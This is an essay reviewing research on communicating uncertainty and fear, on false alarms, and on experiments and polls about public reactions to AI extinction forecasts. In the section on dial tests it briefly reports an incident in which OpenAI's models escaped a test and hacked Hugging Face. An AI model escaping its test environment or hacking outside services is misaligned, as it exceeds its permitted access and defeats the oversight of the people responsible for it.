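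The newest synthesis suggests that hedging usually makes little difference to trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Individually, 23 of the studies had found none. But most of the studies used made-up communicators, and people may react differently to a scientist they have already seen on television.

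An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty in migration figures. But in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues propose that people trust a message less when it hedges something they already believe. If so, someone convinced that AI will kill everyone may trust a forecast less when it gives a range, while a sceptic may trust it more.

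Telling people about uncertainty can change what they do even when it does not change whom they trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about an experiment on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. People were less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge if they had learned how uncertain the evidence was. This is sensible, since a precaution that may not work is worth less trouble.

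### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, tested psychologists' earlier view that people simply prefer confident advisers. It separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 people, many of whom predicted the results of sports games. Some advisers said "I am not sure" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs would win. Others said the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning.

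Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind when an adviser gave a 57% chance. When choosing between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception: participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

An adviser who says "I am not sure" is describing their own knowledge, which may be poor, while one who says "57%" is describing the game, which nobody can predict with certainty. A scientist can therefore say with complete confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%, and does not need to raise the figure to 95% to sound competent.

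People also act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, ran 12 further studies with 17,615 participants. They paid people for accurate predictions, mostly of sports scores, and let them use an adviser's forecast. Some participants saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with a range, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

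The researchers suggest that a range helps people spot their own bad guesses. Someone who had predicted 80 points could see that their guess was well outside the range. But experts' estimates of extinction risk cover nearly every possible answer, so a reader who sees all of them can't rule out much.

Most of these studies were about sport, where fans know that results are hard to predict and learn within hours who was right. Confidence may be more persuasive when people never learn who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs with an adviser's help. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. Confident advisers gained credibility when they were right and got low ratings when they were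 wrong.

In a second study, where information about the advisers' accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying the records of more confident advisers, even though those advisers could more easily mislead them.

Forecasts of extinction are closer to the second study than to the football games, because readers cannot learn the true answer. The forecaster who says 95% therefore keeps the advantage of sounding sure. A reporter can reduce that advantage by printing the forecaster's record on settled questions. American newspapers took nearly eleven months to do this for Browning's earthquake predictions.

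### What readers think "likely" means

Another problem is that readers translate words such as "likely" into very different numbers. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published an experiment conducted in 24 countries and 17 languages, in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probability they thought the scientists had in mind. Their answers were typically much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought the answers closer to the IPCC's definitions.

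Climate scientists mostly worry that "very likely" sounds too weak. For a disaster that most experts doubt, the more important mistake is overestimating the risk. A reader told that extinction is "very unlikely" may think of 20 or 30%, which is higher than most AI researchers' estimates.

The phrase also hides large differences between experts. It fits both a probability of 5% and LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, although the first is more than 500 times the second. For an outcome as bad as extinction, that difference could determine whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

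Readers can misunderstand numbers too, but they can compare one expert's 10% with another's 1%, which they can't do with "a real risk" and "a remote risk".

### Reporting doubt without softening the forecast

One way reporters can add doubt to a confident minority forecast is to soften the claim, as in "AI could wipe out humanity, researcher warns". "Could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 95% chance, so readers can't tell that this researcher is nearly certain. The softer wording also makes an unusual forecast look like an ordinary one.

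The other way to hedge is by attribution, which means reporting the forecast exactly and saying who holds it, as in "one forecaster puts it at 95%, most surveyed researchers far lower". This preserves the forecaster's confidence and attributes the doubt to the researchers who hold it.

In Gustafson and Rice's review, disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to reduce belief, but whether lower belief is a bad result depends on the claim. When readers of a balanced article became less sure that vaccines are safe, they moved away from the evidence. A reader who believes a 95% forecast less after learning that few researchers share it has responded reasonably to true information. Reporting that few share it also leaves readers free to examine the argument and trust the outlier anyway.

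"Far lower" is vague, and given Budescu's results, some readers may take it to mean 40%. A number is better, for example "half of the researchers in a 2023 survey put it at 5% or less". The two figures also have to be about the same event. Comparing the survey's 5% with Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional forecast could exaggerate the disagreement.

Some readers will distrust the majority. Gustafson and Rice describe a study by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people read that 60, 80 or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. Reporters can't prevent this distrust, but they can explain how researchers carried out the survey so that readers can judge it.

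The cancer experiments suggest that reporters should also ask forecasters about their own doubts. Asking "What would change your mind?" lets forecasters state the limitations themselves, and in the experiments that kind of hedge raised trust. If the reporter then prints the survey beside the answer, readers learn how sure the forecaster is and how unusual that confidence is.

### Do frightening messages put people off?

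People who want the public to act on a danger disagree about whether to use fear. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) is the best-known evidence that fear can backfire. They reasoned that many people believe the world is basically just, that a disaster which kills innocent people threatens this belief, and that people can protect it by doubting the disaster.

Feinberg and Willer gave 97 Berkeley students one of two versions of a news article about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one went on to describe devastation and the other possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the version about devastation increased scepticism about global warming and the one about solutions reduced it.

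In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested either that the world is just or that it is unjust, and then watched alarming climate videos. Those who had unscrambled the "just" sentences were afterwards more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

These experiments are small. The second had about 22 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect, and a striking result from so few people is often partly luck. In the first, the frightening article also lacked the solutions, so it may have put people off by leaving them with nothing to do rather than by scaring them.

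Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to a comparison group or to one of 11 short messages or exercises, including a gloomy account of the effects of climate change meant to provoke negative emotions. Participants then said how much they believed in climate change and supported climate policies, and whether they would share a message about climate change. They could also do a tedious number-spotting task to raise money for planting trees.

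| Outcome | What increased it most | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a climate message | The gloomy message | 12.1% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Belief in climate change | Making the threat feel closer to home | 2.3% |
| Planting trees | Nothing | None |

The increase in sharing after the gloomy message was the largest improvement in any outcome, but the message also reduced tree planting. Despair may explain the fall, but people who had just read something upsetting may also have had less patience for a dull task. Sharing takes only a second, so the 150 million views of Coxon's post are poor evidence of how many people would do anything about AI.

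Health campaigns have produced more encouraging results. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour as intended, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, instead of a lasting change of habit.

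Most of those studies were about health, where readers can often protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated, and may see the results. Ordinary readers have no similar way to protect themselves from superintelligence, and their options are mostly political. Frightening stories about AI may therefore produce more worry and sharing than action, though climate and health studies can't establish that.

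These studies mostly measured whether fear persuades people, which is what a campaigner wants to know. A journalist should also want to know whether fear leaves people with an accurate idea of the risk. If people are already too worried, a message that worries them more misleads them, even if it contains no false statements.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Participants ran a town's road service through a series of winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt the roads, then decided whether to salt them. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost far more. LeClerc and Joslyn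 varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary.

People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, but when the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

Giving a probability with a warning helps people expect false alarms. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000. The town should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. If every warning comes on a night with a 20% chance, four out of five will be false alarms, even though the forecasts are perfect and salting was right each time. People who saw only the warnings, without the 20% figure, may conclude that the forecaster is incompetent.

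About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so their effects can be studied outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different recent false-alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher. They adjusted for factors such as tornado strength, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways they could not measure.

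Surveys of residents give conflicting evidence on whether this happens because people stop listening. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate did not match the real rate or predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent if they don't know how many there have been, unless they learn from their neighbours to ignore warnings.

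In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents reported taking shelter, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to report doing so. Respondents may have described their own behaviour too favourably. Simmons and Sutter used data on deaths and injuries, which are harder to misreport, so their evidence that false alarms do some harm deserves more weight.

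Hurricane evacuations give another reason to doubt that false alarms strongly affect how people respond to later warnings. In 1996 officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the first false alarm played little part in their decisions about the second storm. But a near miss is quite different from a threat that never existed, because people could see on television that Bertha was real and had hit somewhere else.

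Health researchers have studied failed reassurances, which are closer to missed warnings than to false alarms. In an experiment with 800 people, reported in *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had a fictional health authority announce that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, and then change its position. The authority lost less trust when it had stated the uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. Trust in a government representative fell after a vaccine proved less effective than first stated, but it fell less among people who had originally been told that the figure was uncertain.

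One agency issues tornado warnings many times a year, and residents soon learn whether each was right, but warnings of catastrophe come from different people about different dangers, sometimes decades apart. None of these experiments tested whether a failed forecast about Arctic ice makes people less willing to believe a later one about the Atlantic, or whether a pandemic that proved milder than forecast makes them doubt a warning about AI. Readers might reasonably trust Wadhams less because of his missed dates, but those dates are very weak evidence about other forecasters.

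Extinction forecasts with early dates will be tested in public. If humanity is still here in 2030, many people will remember Coxon's post as a false alarm, although it described only what might happen.

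## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

A few researchers have directly tested messages about extinction from AI. In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 Americans and Britons. People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but still thought present harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely.

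A message about AI can change how likely people think a catastrophe is, how much they worry about it, which policies they support and what they are willing to do. These don't always change together. Someone may think extinction is 10% likely and hardly ever worry about it. Another person may find the idea of extinction absurd but still support safety tests because the tests would catch other faults too. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

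### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about extinction, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits, except for a comparison group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ only in topic.

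The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The June study also used a ten-point scale, and ratings on it rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, that rise is about half as large as those on the five-point scale, and it could be due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large, is below 0.05. By that standard, three or four of the 69 tests would probably look significant even if the headlines did nothing, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines.

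| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
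| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

These ratings are closer to estimates of probability than to measures of worry, though not very good ones. The capability question asked how likely it was that "AI will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so someone who was sure that AI could kill everyone but thought it wouldn't could still give a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi saw that the question was muddled and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years. They charted those answers but gave no figure for how much the extinction headlines changed how likely people thought catastrophe was. They also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition, but the article's main text gives no results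 for either.

Participants thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as present harms. Taken literally, this means they thought losing control of AI would be no worse than biased decisions and misinformation. More likely, many people put everything serious near the top of the scale, or couldn't set aside their doubts that a catastrophe would happen. The answers therefore can't show how people weigh a small chance of extinction against a much likelier but smaller harm, the comparison Price's argument about catastrophic risks requires.

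### What the distraction claim says

Many articles, including the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised, complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. This could mean that readers who hear about extinction care less about present harms, that editors run fewer stories about them, or that lawmakers spend less time on them. Hoes and Gilardi tested only the claim about readers.

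Five headlines about extinction probably don't distract readers much from present harms, though they may do so a little. In the May experiment, the headlines lowered the judged impact of present harms by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In June, with more participants, the judged impact rose slightly. A rough calculation from the published P values puts the average of the two results at a fall of about 0.16 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05.

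The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. People in that group had read no headlines at all, while critics object that extinction stories take the place of stories about present harms. To test that claim, researchers should compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups and charted their ratings, but the text of the article reports no test of the difference.

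The experiments also can't show what editors and lawmakers would have done without the extinction warnings. People can worry about two dangers at once, as Price and Connelly argued, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. Participants also saw the headlines only once. Five extinction headlines in a row is more than most readers see in a day, but it is very different from months of coverage.

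Prideaux (2026) makes a broader version of the claim in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*. He describes a community gathering shortly after floods in Nepal, where people crowded round a phone showing a meme about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, and complains that the imagined apocalypse captivates people more than the climate disaster already under way. The story illustrates the worry well but is weak evidence for it, because the floods might have got no more attention without the meme. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other social issues were, but the answers again aren't in the main text.

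### An hour at Harvard

Headlines take seconds to read, so a longer argument might change people's minds more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would, because they learn from human writing.

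In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin reported the audience's estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median's jump from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change. People chose from seven bands, such as 40 to 60% and 60 to 80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its band, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points. Most people (61%) chose the same band both times. Of the rest, 29 people moved up and six moved down.

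| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have made their estimates diverge, possibly because newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time while the others had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares also suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and expertise was self-reported.

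The share of the audience who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares treat this as further evidence that people had really changed their minds. They may be right, but experts still disagree widely, so an hour's discussion is a poor reason for a newcomer to feel surer of any particular number.

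There are other reasons for caution. The audience was self-selected, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys. The speaker, Soares, was also a co-author of the study and the president of an institute that campaigns on this danger. People who have just heard a talk may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously.

The study also lacked a comparison group, ideally a similar audience listening to a sceptic for an hour. If newcomers would move 12 points towards any speaker's view, the result would be better evidence that talks persuade people than that Soares's case is strong.

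Respondents also said whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96%, and strong agreement from 73 to 85%. With 93% already agreeing, there was little room to measure persuasion, and respondents could agree with the statement without supporting any particular law.

### Does the effect last?

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked more than 3,000 readers to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, used for comparison, was about whether people live in a computer simulation. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the rise remained a month later. None of the four AI essays was clearly more persuasive than the others.

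Alexander measured worry and estimated likelihood separately. Readers' ratings of the chance that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8 out of ten, and their ratings of the chance that a hostile one would defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. These increases are about as large as the increase in worry. Readers who had known only a little about the subject became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the average increase. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for the pattern among Harvard's newcomers.

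The participants were readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk, and Alexander had written one of the essays, though he removed the authors' names. A commenter suggested that some readers were just being polite to a writer they liked. About a third of the participants did not return for the second survey. The half-point rise among these readers in 2016 is a poor guide to how a television audience would react in 2026, but the experiment does show that reading about AI risk can change people's answers for more than a few hours.

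### Victims and a real incident

Individual victims tend to move people more than statistics do, and Tabi Ward tested whether this is true of harms from AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes the experiment, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Some stories focused on one victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

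The most compelling story, and the only one not based on a news report, was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. A journalist can therefore make an imaginary disaster more worrying by inventing a victim. But the extra worry has no basis in evidence, because an invented victim doesn't show readers how likely the disaster is. Extinction also has no individual victim who stands out from everyone else.

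A real incident may do more to persuade doubters than a warning from someone important. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

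For August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect and says that catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to participants.

The firm gives no participant numbers. It had also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so it can't be sure what made the difference. It names no client, but it was looking for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" and called its own message "pro-safety" and the rival one "opposition", so its findings are best treated as advice to a campaign.

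If the result is right, it is partly encouraging, because an actual security failure is better evidence than an executive's opinion and should be more persuasive. But a reporter who describes the incident and then quotes someone predicting extinction should explain how the one could lead to the other. Otherwise, readers may take the incident as proof of the prediction.

### Support for rules without fear of extinction

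Participants in the July dial tests supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to specific rules.

A person can want companies to report serious incidents without having any view on whether AI will end the world. Polls showing support for AI regulation are therefore not evidence that the public accepts the forecasts of Yudkowsky or Coxon.

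Alarming articles can increase support for regulation, though perhaps not by much. In a university-funded experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its risks or its benefits. On a seven-point scale, those who read about the risks supported further AI development 0.67 points less than people who read only the definition, and rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important. The article about benefits made people more favourable to AI but did not reduce their support for regulation.

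The article on risks was about jobs, schools, health care and public safety, so the experiment can't show what effect a story about extinction would have. The researchers also dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which is too little time to read 400 words. But the rule applied only to the groups given an article. Bored or hurried people stayed in the comparison group, which could account for some of the difference between the groups.

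A single sentence about extinction seems to have very little effect on support for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) told some people that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message. Some participants also saw pictures of frightening AIs from films. The experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, when most people had less reason to take the sentence seriously.

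### Which messages make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Participants found the messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children, and found those about existential risk least compelling.

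This method ranks the themes against one another, so existential risk could have come last even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act. The test had no control group that read no messages, so it can't show whether the messages about extinction had any effect. Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme. Mental health, for example, ranked low mostly because of one message about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real.

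Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction message fails because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives. They didn't test any of these explanations. A simpler explanation is that people probably find a message less compelling when they think the danger it describes is unlikely. The Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment thought a catastrophe less likely than present harms.

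In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran a larger British experiment that tried to measure action more directly. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about one of 11 harms from AI. Extinction again came last and environmental damage first, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, lists scores from the group's index of willingness to act as 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

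The American and British tests had similar results for messages about extinction but not for messages about jobs, which won easily in one test and did only moderately well in the other. This may be because people can find a message compelling without acting on it. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

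More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a stated intention. But the post gives that figure only for all 11 groups together, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, but the researchers did not randomly assign it, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

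The organisations behind these tests have their own aims. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the American test by one of the groups that ran it, describes the goal as creating "policy demand" for measures against AI risks. That goal doesn't suggest a bias against the extinction message. Trippenbach and colleagues believe the danger is real and write that early warnings moved them to act, so the ranking was probably an unwelcome surprise to some of their readers.

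Social Change Lab's result fits its supporters' interests more closely. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group asked for money to find messages that AI safety campaigners could use, and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. The ZNetwork article presents the finding about the environment as a reason to fund campaigns against data centres, and reports that the Climate Emergency Fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. These interests are still relevant, although the researchers registered their plans before the experiment, which limits their freedom to pick a convenient result.

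The LessWrong post argues that public behaviour confirms the ranking. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The townspeople were also opposing a specific building, which their council could block.

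A large part of the problem may be that people have nothing similar to do about superintelligence. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that most people in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, and offers seven projects they could help with. Health research gives this approach some support, because frightening messages worked better when they also told people what to do. A fair test of the extinction message would include a specific request, such as asking a named politician to vote for a particular bill, and would add an equally specific request to the message about data centres.

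Editors should be careful about using any of these rankings to choose stories. A campaigner can reasonably drop a message that doesn't move people, but a newspaper that chose its stories this way would cover data centres more than extinction because readers find data centres easier to fight. How easy a harm is to fight has nothing to do with how likely or how bad it is.

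## Opinion polls and political attention

Experiments show how a message affects the people researchers ask to read it. Opinion polls cover the wider public, but their results depend heavily on the question. Depending on the measure, 73%, 27% or 4% of Americans seem to take extinction from AI seriously.

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier. Two older polls asked people to name the most likely causes of human extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) questioned 2,444 adults online, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,128. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll on the pace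 of AI by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| What pollsters asked Americans | Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |
| How fast is AI developing? | October 2026 | 64% too fast | Fortune |
| Will AI make humanity extinct? | May–June 2026 | 27% likely | The Argument |
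| Which three causes of extinction are likeliest? | August 2025 | 16% included AI | YouGov |
| Will AI cause extinction within 50 years? | April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Will it do so within 10 years? | April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Which one cause of extinction is likeliest? | April 2023 | 4% chose AI | Rethink Priorities |

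Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at 1% could truthfully say they were concerned. Respondents may also have been thinking of people misusing AI, not a machine that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 73% is therefore a poor measure of how many people accept Hubinger's forecast.

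The 4% who chose AI is low partly because Rethink Priorities allowed only one answer, and 42% of people chose nuclear war. Someone who gave nuclear war an 11% chance of ending humanity and AI a 10% chance would have chosen only nuclear war. YouGov allowed three answers, and four times as many people included AI.

Questions that make people choose among dangers can also distort comparisons between parties. In YouGov's poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats included AI among their three choices. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI.

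The question about pace isn't about extinction, so people with different worries could all say that AI is moving too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up *The Terminator*.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the statistics website Our World in Data, compares five recent American surveys about AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though many people chose a middle answer when the pollster offered one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

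Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew got 3% with a random sample. YouGov and Rethink Priorities used online panels that people sign up for, so some of the gap between their results and Quinnipiac's could come from differences in who answered.

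Polls consistently find that Americans dislike AI more than they like it, which is different from expecting it to kill them. Their dislike may also be unusual. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed.

### Worry is not a probability

Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concern" is ambiguous in polls on AI. When people say they are concerned that AI might end the human race, they may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

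Questions about concern and questions about daily worry get quite different answers. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about negative effects of any kind from AI, and 72% said little or not at all.

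Journalists often blur the difference. Roser restated Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who "believe there is a risk". That is fair if "risk" includes tiny risks, but readers may imagine a large one. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, described this as fear in its headline.

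Poll responses also depend on the time limit in the question. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no limit, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next ten years, only 9% thought it was at least moderately likely. The two polls used different scales, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap. But the Rethink Priorities figure rose to 22% when the limit was extended to 50 years.

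The Argument's poll shows that believing AI will probably cause extinction can have little to do with making AI a political priority. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

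According to the headline, these voters "don't care". But people could name only two issues, so some may have put the cost of living and health care first. Others may have said "likely" without much thought. It is hard to believe that a quarter of voters really expect humanity to die out and see it as a minor issue.

People also see AI as a bigger danger to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly half (48.6%) put AI in the top two categories of risk for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so many of them probably had other harms in mind.

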